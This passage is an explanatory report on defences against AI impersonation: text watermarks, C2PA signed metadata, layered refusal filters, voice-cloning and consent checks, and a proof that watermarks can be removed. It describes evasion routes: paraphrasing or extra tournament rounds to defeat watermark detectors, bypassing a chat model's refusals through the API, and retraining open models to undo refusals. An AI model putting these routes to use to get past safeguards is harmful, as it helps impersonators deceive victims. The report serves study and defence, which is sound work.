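4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-round score wins, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The four winners compete on their second-round scores, and the last two on their third-round scores. The software writes the final winner.

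Most of the team's experiments used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion candidates per token. The software can instead calculate the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly.

A tournament with two candidates in each match leaves each word's average probability unchanged. Suppose again that "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and consider a single match. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 84%. If the scores are reversed, it wins only when both candidates are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. If both words score 0 or both score 1, its chance stays at 60%. These four combinations of scores are equally likely, so its average chance is 60%.

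To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores of all its tokens in every round and takes the average:

Score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ),

where m is the number of rounds, T the number of tokens, and gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) the score of token xₜ in round l, given the seed rₜ. Unwatermarked text averages about 0.5 and watermarked text scores higher. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, show that extra tournament rounds can defeat a detector that uses this average.

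If the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, the seed repeats and the watermark would favour the same words again. This can make the model repeat itself in a loop, so the software skips the watermark for any sequence it has already used. Google can make the watermark stronger by putting more than two competitors in each match, but this changes the average probabilities and somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

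Before Google adopted the system for its Gemini chatbot, the team sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

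The live trial is good evidence that watermarking did not make Gemini noticeably worse. It did not test whether the watermark survives editing, because users rated Gemini's unedited answers. In separate tests, Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than the Gumbel method in texts of the same length, especially when the model had little choice of words.

### OpenAI's textGrain

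OpenAI introduced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. Like the Gumbel method, it leaves the average probabilities unchanged, but it limits how much the key can influence each choice. The rest of the choice remains random, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that the standard form of textGrain is harder to detect than the Gumbel method when people have edited the text heavily and the model's word choices were highly predictable. For a text of n tokens, they assume that a fraction n⁻ᵖ of the tokens keep the watermark, and that the chance of the model choosing anything but the most likely token is about n⁻ᵠ. As texts get longer, a detector can reliably find textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2, and the Gumbel watermark only if 2p + q is below 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, only the Gumbel watermark is detectable. The result describes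 a limit for very long texts, so it gives no detection rate for an ordinary email. The weakness comes from textGrain's particular construction, since the two researchers also built a toy method that keeps just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but its documents give no figures for the comparison.

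### Why short or predictable text is hard to watermark

All these methods depend on the model having more than one plausible choice of word. Researchers measure this as entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain. In a single tournament match between words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the winner's average score is 0.62, compared with 0.5 by chance. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the average is only 0.505, so the margin above chance is 24 times smaller. Because random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of tokens, a detector would need almost 600 times as many of these predictable tokens to be equally confident.

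Factual text has many such tokens. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in the corrections. The problem may get worse as models improve, because larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, according to Dathathri and colleagues. *TTMark* (2026) gets more from the remaining choices by watermarking tokens in pairs. When entropy is low, this raises the z-score by a factor of about √2, as much as doubling the length of the text would.

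Watermarks are harder to detect in shorter texts, even when the model has plenty of choice. OpenAI's detector found textGrain in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Rijo doesn't give a figure for very short messages. If detector scores follow a bell curve and the signal grows with the square root of the length, the 80% result implies a detection rate of only about 23% for 50-token messages. Under the same assumptions, cutting the false positive rate to 3 in 100,000 would reduce detection of the 200-token passages from 80% to about 20%.

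These limits are serious for impersonation because the messages are often short. The WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman asked for urgent help with a transaction, which takes about 20 tokens. If a model with a green-list watermark had written it and 45% of the tokens were green, as in the earlier example before rewriting, the expected z-score would be about 2.1. At that rate, a message needs about 75 tokens to reach a z-score of 4 on average, and about half of the messages of that length would still fall short. Names, sums of money and account details leave the model even less choice of tokens. SynthID-Text's published set-up also calculates each seed from the four preceding tokens, so a detector that sees only the message can't use its first four tokens.

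An investigator could combine many messages from the same account to get a stronger signal, and a fake report or press release may be long enough on its own. But the impersonator can reword the text. OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after edits to a quarter of the words, and Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *Vaporizer* that automatic paraphrasing weakens SynthID-Text too.

A positive result can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate press releases could give them an AI watermark. A ministry's genuine announcement might therefore test positive because Claude translated it, while an imitation that a fraudster typed by hand tests negative.

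### Which services watermark text

By late 2026, three major AI companies had started to watermark text:

- **Google** has watermarked text in the Gemini app and website since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). The Australian publication Information Age reports that SynthID now marks most of the text that Google's AI generates.
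- **Anthropic** uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key, so its detector cannot recognise Gemini's text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all its current models and many older ones as supported, worldwide and including access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On some older models the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens.
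- **OpenAI** announced on 5 October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. Business customers who use its models through the API, its interface for developers, can turn textGrain on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

Meta and Microsoft have also signed the EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content, but signing doesn't mean that a particular product already watermarks its text. The EU's legal duty to mark such content has an exception for "very short text".

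These watermarks carry less information than SynthID's image watermark. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

Most people who receive a suspicious message can't use these detectors, as Stellman (2026) explains for Claude in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic is offering its detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, as well as to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. A bank that wants to check incoming messages fits none of these categories. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It has kept its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In *Our approach to EU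 text provenance rules*, it describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

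## How signed provenance metadata works

Unlike a watermark, signed metadata leaves the picture or recording unchanged. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition formed in 2021 by Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, a scheme from Microsoft and the BBC. The standard now covers photographs, video, audio, PDFs and most other kinds of file, according to the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026).

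### One photograph from camera to viewer

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a foreign minister with a camera that supports C2PA. As Wersényi and Koech explain in *Content Credentials* (2026), the record takes shape in several steps:

1. The camera writes assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One might give the camera model, and another might state that the picture came from a camera sensor.
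2. It calculates a hash of the file, for example with a function called SHA-256, and stores the result in another assertion. The hash is a string of 256 bits that depends on all the data the function reads. C2PA calls this link between record and file a hard binding.
3. It lists the hashes of the assertions in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. A timestamp authority, an outside service, can add a signed token showing when the signature already existed.
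5. The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and attaches it to the file.

An AI generator can follow the same steps, with an assertion that the picture is AI-generated.

A picture editor at a newspaper then crops the photograph. The editing software adds a second manifest, which lists the crop, refers to the first manifest and contains a hash of the new file. A verifier can still check the camera's signature on the first manifest, but can't recalculate the original hash, because the cropped file no longer contains all the original data. Viewers therefore have to trust that the editing software recorded its changes accurately. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA for this, arguing that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the result in a way viewers can't detect.

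To check the latest signature, a verifier needs the matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them. The key comes in a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. A higher authority may vouch for the first authority, forming a chain. Anyone can make a certificate with Nikon's name on it, so the verifier also checks that the chain leads to an authority on C2PA's trust list. The verifier then recalculates the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest.

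### Changing one pixel or deleting the manifest

If a forger changes one pixel of the minister's face, about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash change, and the verifier reports a mismatch. The forger could write the new hash into the manifest, but the assertion containing it would no longer match the claim. Correcting the claim would invalidate the signature, and making a new signature requires the signer's private key. The forger could sign with another key, but the verifier would show a different signer or an untrusted one.

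Harmless changes break the hard binding too. If a chat app recompresses the picture but leaves the manifest in place, the hash no longer matches, and the mismatch doesn't show whether someone altered the file maliciously.

Deleting the whole manifest is easier. The verifier then finds no Content Credentials, just as it would with a photograph from a camera that doesn't sign. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard doesn't protect against complete removal. IPTC defends this as a deliberate choice, arguing that many programs have legitimate reasons to remove metadata and that forcing them to keep it could harm compatibility and users' control.

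### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone signed the record with a particular certificate's key, and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since. The protected part may not be the whole file, because C2PA allows exclusion ranges, stretches of data that the hash skips, partly so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in such a range. They changed the location, and a verifier that had passed C2PA's certification displayed the false one without a warning.

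The signature doesn't show that the scene was real. The minister could be an actor, or the photographer could have pointed the camera at a deepfake on a screen. An AI-generated portrait of the minister can also carry a valid signature from the company that generated it. In that case the manifest should record that AI was used, but a viewer who sees only that the file has valid credentials could mistake them for proof that the portrait is genuine.

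### Identity assertions and impersonation

Someone who receives a video of a minister needs to know whether the ministry released it, which a camera's signature can't show. Under C2PA's current rules, hardware and software products sign manifests. A person or organisation vouches for content through a separate identity assertion, which has its own signature and certificate.

Under Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* specification, a person or organisation signs a list of hashes of other assertions in the manifest. This ties the signature to one file, so an impostor can't simply copy it onto another. Creator Assertions takes the signature to mean that the named person or organisation authorised the content or took part in making it.

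In the Rubio case, the impostor could have made a fake voicemail with a tool that signs its output and gotten a valid tool signature. But to produce a valid identity assertion from the State Department, the impostor would have needed the department's private key or a certificate that some authority had issued by mistake.

News publishers have the most developed version of this system. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers, which every verifier that complies with the identity specification must support. IPTC confirms that applicants publish news but does not judge its quality or truth. A certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and most of the remaining expense is integrating signing into a newsroom's systems. In July 2026, IPTC listed seven commercial signing products that newsrooms could integrate, but knew of only one with built-in support for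 the identity assertions it recommends. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a finished video file. C2PA also has a specification for live streams, but IPTC knew of no production system that used it.

### Recovering a lost manifest

When a platform or chat app strips a file's metadata, it removes any identity assertion along with the rest of the manifest. C2PA's remedy is soft binding. The publisher stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, and either embeds an identifier in the picture as a watermark or stores a fingerprint calculated from the picture. A verifier that receives a stripped copy reads the watermark or recalculates the fingerprint, then uses it to look up the manifest.

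In their guidance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies call the combination of all three techniques Durable Content Credentials. Google already applies both C2PA metadata and SynthID to images from Gemini, and IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced it will do the same with its AI-generated content.

Soft binding is less exact than a hash. A watermark has to survive cropping and recompression, so it may also survive a small but important edit. If a forger changes the minister's badge or expression and the watermark survives, the verifier may then retrieve the genuine manifest for an altered picture. Checking the original hash wouldn't reliably identify the edit, because harmless recompression also causes a mismatch. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison, though a person might not notice a subtle change in a thumbnail.

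A forged watermark could likewise lead to another picture's manifest. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture by accident, and the risk grows with the size of the database. If a database held a billion pictures and each comparison had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, an unrelated picture would have a 63% chance of matching at least one entry.

The lookup also requires a working database and the right watermark reader. Most watermark systems are proprietary, and C2PA currently expects verifiers to query every registered system. One proposal is to add a second, open watermark that identifies which company the verifier should ask. Adobe's open TrustMark could do this, but IPTC warns that a public design makes a watermark easier to remove deliberately.

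### The Nikon Z6III flaw

All of these checks assume that the camera signed only what it should have. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs through the new Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators who need their work to be trusted. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera would sign the result even if one of the pictures came from a camera without C2PA signing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) notes that the feature was technically still in beta.

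Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later used the same weakness to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the original, not a photograph of a screen. The attack needed a Z6III that already had a certificate, but the camera itself applied a valid signature to the wrong picture, so there was no need to break the cryptography.

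PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that cameras that already had certificates could keep signing photographs after Nikon suspended the service, until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's cloud. Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Genuine photographs therefore lost their credentials along with the fakes.

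Revoking a certificate works only if verifiers check for revocation, and the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the tools to check, his fakes failed verification. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 and report that Adobe's inspection tool still accepted a fake's signature more than six months later. Another verifier marked the signature invalid, but neither tool reported the revocation.

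Nikon's flaw was specific to one feature of one camera. But *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented a fake image and a fake video with signatures identifying them as Pixel camera originals, even though Google's camera app had the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines.

### Critics and defenders of the standard

*Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver, according to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*.

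Golaszewski and colleagues make a more technical case. They used formal methods, which examine a protocol mathematically for sequences of events that could defeat it, and also tested verification tools. Their main objections concern four parts of the system:

- **Revocation:** C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly for privacy. The permitted method asks a server about a specific certificate, which can reveal what someone is viewing. The researchers want verifiers to download a complete list of revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less.
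- **Timestamps:** The timestamp refers to the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace it without invalidating the signature, which could make an old statement by a minister look recent.
- **Expiry:** A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
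- **Certification:** C2PA's conformance programme relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine a product's source code or test how it works.

IPTC answers such criticism by noting that C2PA uses the same kind of cryptography as internet banking. It adds that recent versions have fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that the conformance programme vets products before adding them to the trust list. It also cites reviews by the US standards agency NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries.

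Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, but say that C2PA combines its parts badly, so appealing to established cryptography doesn't answer their main objection. For example, requiring a timestamp doesn't help if an attacker can swap it for another. The intelligence agencies' support is also less reassuring than it sounds, since one of the researchers works at the NSA. The researchers say that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

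IPTC is helping newsrooms adopt signed provenance metadata, but Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Nikon case supports their caution, because a known fake continued to pass verification after Nikon had taken the steps it was responsible for.

### Cameras, phones and Apple's alternative

Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have all released cameras that support C2PA. Canon (2026) began offering its system for two of its cameras to news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google supports the standard on Pixel phones, and Samsung adds C2PA metadata to pictures edited with AI on the Galaxy S25. But Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that journalists and technologists at a June event found the standard hard to implement successfully, partly because it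 affects every step of producing content.

Since September, people have also been able to read Content Credentials in Google Messages on Android, where a fake might reach them. They have to press and hold a picture, video or audio file, then open its information page. The app shows the file's recorded history but doesn't judge whether the content is real (Sood, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, 2026).

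Apple chose a different design for the iPhone 18 Pro. In an optional camera mode called Reference Image, the sensor signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system can alter it. If the user wants a viewable version, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, process the picture and sign the result. Apple also gives each picture two timestamps, one from before the capture and one from after, so viewers can see the period in which it was taken. The phone requests a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average.

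This closes some of the gaps an attacker could exploit in a camera that signs a picture only after software has processed it. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS calls it the most reliable approach yet to showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory has worked on C2PA's guiding principles and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. Apple can also revoke fraudulent pictures and uses an AI model to look for sensor data that its hardware shouldn't produce.

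Developers objected in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) that a sensor can still record a fake shown on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for this. Reference Image deliberately doesn't identify the photographer, so it could help show that a camera captured the minister, but not that the ministry released the picture. The developers also pointed out that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

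### Privacy

Some people have good reasons to hide who made a recording. WITNESS describes a documentary filmmaker who wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email address and country during installation. Masnick (2026) uses this scenario to argue that rules meant to expose AI content could identify people who never used AI.

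C2PA allows people to redact sensitive details, but IPTC says many tools don't yet support this well. It advises publishers to remove all earlier C2PA metadata and attach a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for, along with an identity assertion. This protects the source, but viewers lose the original camera's record and have to trust the publisher. Apple instead uses the same signature for every finished reference image, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

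IPTC hopes that people will come to treat missing C2PA metadata as a sign that content might not be trustworthy. If they do, a witness who deletes a manifest for safety could face the same suspicion as a forger who deletes one to hide an edit. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) examines how missing metadata can count against content.

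## How AI services refuse to imitate real people

Signed metadata helps people judge a file that already exists, while a refusal is meant to prevent a fake from being made. The user sees a single refusal, but it can come from any of several layers of checks, each using different information. OpenAI has described its layers in some detail for ChatGPT's image generator and for Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025 and closed in April 2026.

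### The layers a request passes through

A user might ask an app for a video of a named foreign minister telling the public to move their savings to a new bank.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in their version of 20 November, ban fraud, impersonation and the use of a person's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Users who break these rules can lose access. That threat does little to stop the first video from a new account, which has no history to examine, but it matters more when an account keeps trying. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes automated tools and human reviewers that look for repeated attempts.

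Next, a filter checks the prompt. In the current version of ChatGPT's image generator, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies before the generator receives it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A similar filter for video would detect the minister's name next to a suspicious financial instruction. It would have less evidence if the user described the minister without naming him, or if a script such as "Please call me back on this number" were harmless until someone sent it to a victim.

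Many apps also pass requests through a chat model before they reach the generator. The chat model can use the whole conversation, and its training may lead it to decline or suggest a fictional politician instead. But training only makes a refusal more likely, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time.

If the user uploads a portrait of the minister, another check examines the picture. OpenAI's image system analyses the picture and the prompt together, because a harmless picture and a harmless prompt can produce a harmful edit. Software can often tell that a photograph shows a real person, or a child, but it can't tell from the photograph whether that person agreed. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI largely avoided this problem by restricting uploads that showed photorealistic people. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate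 photographs of family and friends after attesting that they had consent. An attestation is a weak check because an impersonator can lie. OpenAI partly made up for this by setting stricter limits on what these videos could show.

After generation, a classifier checks the result. Sora's classifier examined several frames of each video and a transcript of the sound. This check can catch the minister's face even if the prompt never named him, but only if the software recognises him. It is much less likely to recognise a private person. Because a transcript records only the words, it would not reveal a cloned voice reading a harmless script. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Sora 2 that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

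The last layer is takedown, which relies on users' reports and on scans of what people post. Moderators can see the caption, the account and any complaint from the ministry, so they have much of the context that the earlier layers lack. But by then people may have watched the video, and the company can delete only the copies on its own service, not those that people have downloaded and sent through WhatsApp.

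OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures two of these layers separately and together. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, and 685 of the 3,112 resulting pictures broke its rules. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, missing 27. If the two checks failed independently, they would have missed only about 20, so they tend to miss some of the same pictures.

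In a slower "thinking" mode, the two checks together caught only 87.5% of forbidden pictures. The service was no less safe overall, because the model had answered most bad requests with acceptable pictures. Forbidden pictures that the checks missed made up about 0.8% of all pictures in this mode, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary mode.

None of these figures is specific to impersonation. The published tests of Sora 2 are slightly more relevant because they include a category for sexual content that uses a real person's likeness. The checks blocked 98.4% of that material and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless material. No category covered fraud, so the tests don't measure how often the checks would block, for example, a fake video of a minister giving false financial advice.

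### Voice cloning

The safest design for voices is not to offer cloning. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes this approach in spoken conversations with ChatGPT. The underlying model could imitate a speaker from a short clip, and in testing it occasionally answered in the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices, which the company had created with actors. OpenAI also added a classifier that analysed the speech as the model produced it and stopped the output if the speaker did not match the chosen preset.

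In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision in English was 96%, so about one in 25 of its alarms was false and ended a conversation unnecessarily. These are good results, but the task is fairly easy because the classifier only has to recognise one voice at a time and can reject all others.

A voice-cloning company cannot reject every unfamiliar voice, since customers pay it to copy new ones, but it can keep a list of well-known people and refuse any recording that sounds too much like one of them. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning companies, announced such a list in 2024, called "no-go voices", starting with candidates in American and British elections. A list like this could protect a foreign minister, but it would probably not have protected the law-firm partner whose cloned voice helped to deceive Fideuram's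 chairman.

Adding more names to the list causes more false matches. If the list held 1,000 voices, and an unrelated speaker had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of matching each one, the service would turn away almost 10% of honest customers.

A service can also require a recorded consent statement. The speaker reads a sentence agreeing to the cloning, and software checks that the words are right and that the voice matches the recordings to be cloned. This protects people who are not on any blocklist. A fixed sentence is a weak test because an impostor could reuse an old recording of it, so a careful service changes the wording each time. Even then, an impostor might pass the check by using a clone from another service to read the new sentence. The check also cannot show whether the speaker understood what the clone was for.

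### Consent by enrolment

Sora extended this approach to a person's whole likeness. To appear in videos, users first had to enrol as a "character" (originally called a "cameo") by recording their face and voice and reading out a sequence of numbers, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes. Google uses a similar procedure for avatars in its Gemini app. Users move their head slowly from side to side and read random numbers aloud (Sharma, 2026, *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*).

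These steps are a liveness check, meant to confirm that the person is in front of the camera. A foreign minister's speeches are easy to find online but are unlikely to include the right numbers in the right order, and a still photograph does not show the face from the side. An impostor with good enough real-time face and voice software could in principle produce both the spoken numbers and the side view.

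Enrolled users then decided who could use their character. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the options as "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" (people who follow each other) and "everyone". Users could see every video containing their character, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete any video or withdraw permission at any time. An optional setting placed tighter limits on embarrassing scenes and major changes to the user's appearance. OpenAI also tried to block depictions of public figures who had not enrolled.

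Sora's permission settings gave people far more control than a form or a checkbox, but people approved other users rather than individual scripts. A minister who chose "everyone" would have let strangers make videos of them saying anything Sora's filters allowed. Withdrawing permission did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Sora's website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for developers' access. Google's avatar feature is still running. According to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, it is limited to adults and unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users can share their avatar with other people who have Google accounts.

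Making avatars easier to create can weaken these checks. In July 2026, Google's video editor, Google Vids, began to make avatars from a selfie and a short voice recording, and restricted them to the account holder's own likeness (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). By November, users could simply upload a photograph (Mehta, 2026, *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*). A photograph shows what someone looks like, but not that this person is using the account. To enforce its restriction, a service needs further evidence, such as an earlier live recording to compare with the photograph.

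### Opt-in and opt-out

Enrolment is opt-in, so a service imitates only people who have agreed. OpenAI chose an opt-out system for public figures in ChatGPT's images. Its earlier DALL·E generators had tried to block all pictures of them, but in March 2025 the company began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they asked it not to. It still tried to block sexual, hateful and certain other images. OpenAI gave educational, historical, satirical and political speech as reasons for the change in the new policy, which Willison quotes in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*.

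OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* required explicit consent from any real person whose picture a user edited. This was stricter than the rule for new pictures, since a user could ask for a new picture of a minister by name without the minister's permission.

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the opt-out list in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang argues that AI companies should not decide who is "important enough" for special protection, and that people who can be depicted should decide for themselves. Jang also thinks companies give too much weight to hypothetical harms and too little to the jokes and ideas that a ban would prevent.

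A strict opt-in rule would let politicians block AI satire of themselves. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes two uses of AI video in American politics that autumn. Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, released an advertisement with AI-generated scenes of himself driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos that made Vice President JD Vance look foolish. The rule would allow Cuomo's advertisement, but Newsom would need Vance's permission for his videos.

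Performers and their agents favour opt-in. The talent agency CAA told Meta that no one's likeness or voice should be used without "clear, documented consent", after critics objected to Meta's Muse image generator (Ray (2026), in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Another agency, UTA, called for controls and compensation in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025). The agencies have a financial interest, since they sell access to their clients' likenesses. But opt-in also has a practical advantage for everyone, because opt-out requires people to know about each service and contact it, perhaps only after a fake has spread. Opt-out also does little for private people, because an impersonator is more likely to upload a photograph of them than to request them by name.

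Opt-in prevents impersonation better than opt-out. The satire argument is strongest for cartoons and obvious jokes, and weakest for realistic video and speech that people could mistake for a recording. OpenAI made a similar distinction by using opt-out for still images and opt-in for Sora, and told CJR that highly realistic video and audio raised particular concerns. Its current ban on uses that "could confuse authenticity" also leaves room for parody. Software can apply that rule only roughly, because it can estimate how realistic a video looks but cannot determine how the user will present it.

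An opt-in system has no obvious way to handle people who have died, since they cannot enrol. *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that Sora continued to allow depictions of dead celebrities after OpenAI had tightened its protections for living ones. After disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. appeared, OpenAI maintained that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that estates could ask it to stop the use of a person's likeness (Fortune (2025)), which made the system opt-out for the dead.

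The policy did not always protect even living people. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and OpenAI then promised better protection in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several agencies, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

Other companies set different limits. When CJR compared services in October 2025, Meta AI and xAI's Grok were the least restrictive about public figures, and Google's Gemini had recently begun to allow realistic pictures of them.

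### Developer access and open models

The same generator may refuse a request in an app and accept it through the API that developers use. In ChatGPT, a chat model stands between the user and the image generator. A developer who sends prompts straight to the generator avoids the chat model's refusals, but the company's filters may still apply. In OpenAI's (2025) tests of GPT-4o's image generator, the filters alone gave a safe result 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model raised this to 97.1%, but the combined system also refused more harmless requests. The API can also lack the app's consent steps. If the app's enrolment process is separate from the generator, developers have to build their own.

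The API can also be stricter than ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API rejected image requests that ChatGPT accepted, even with the API's moderation set to "low". One complaint doesn't show how common this is. ChatGPT may have reworded the requests into a form that the filters accepted.

Open models run without a company's filters. Their developers can still train them to refuse, but users can undo this by retraining them. Some people publish versions trained on photographs of a particular person. Anyone who downloads one can generate that person's likeness without supplying a picture.

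### Denying being an AI

A chatbot can also deceive someone without copying a real person, for example by claiming to be a human employee of a bank. Checks on faces and voices don't help in such cases, because no one's likeness is being copied. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The word "sincerely" allows for role-play, in which a user may ask a fictional human character the same question. OpenAI's usage policies have no explicit rule on this, though they ban deceit and forbid customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials. Anthropic's rule protects only people who think to ask, and it doesn't help when a fraudster pastes the model's text into a chat and answers the question themselves.

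## What theory says can be guaranteed

Companies can only test whether a filter or a consent check works. With watermarks and signatures, researchers can also define an attacker precisely and prove what that attacker can or cannot do. The best-known of these proofs shows a weakness in watermarks.

### The random-walk argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as compression or the replacement of a few words. A strong watermark would survive anything an attacker with realistic computing power could do, unless the attacker noticeably spoiled the content. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

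1. **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt x and a possible answer y, the attacker can work out a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1.
2. **The attacker can make small random changes.** A reasonable share of these changes must preserve quality, and a long enough series of them must be able to turn any good answer into any other.

The attacker starts with a watermarked answer, makes a random change, and keeps it only if the result is at least as good as the original. Repeating this produces a random walk through the good answers. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or know which watermark the company uses.

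The walk removes the watermark for much the same reason that shuffling hides the original order of a pack of cards. After enough steps, the current answer no longer depends on the starting one, a condition that mathematicians call mixing. The key influenced only the starting answer, so the final answer is unrelated to the key. The detector is then in the same position as with a text by someone who never saw the watermarked one, and it flags such texts only at its false positive rate. If that rate is ε₁, and ε₂ measures how much the final answer still depends on the first, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

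(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).

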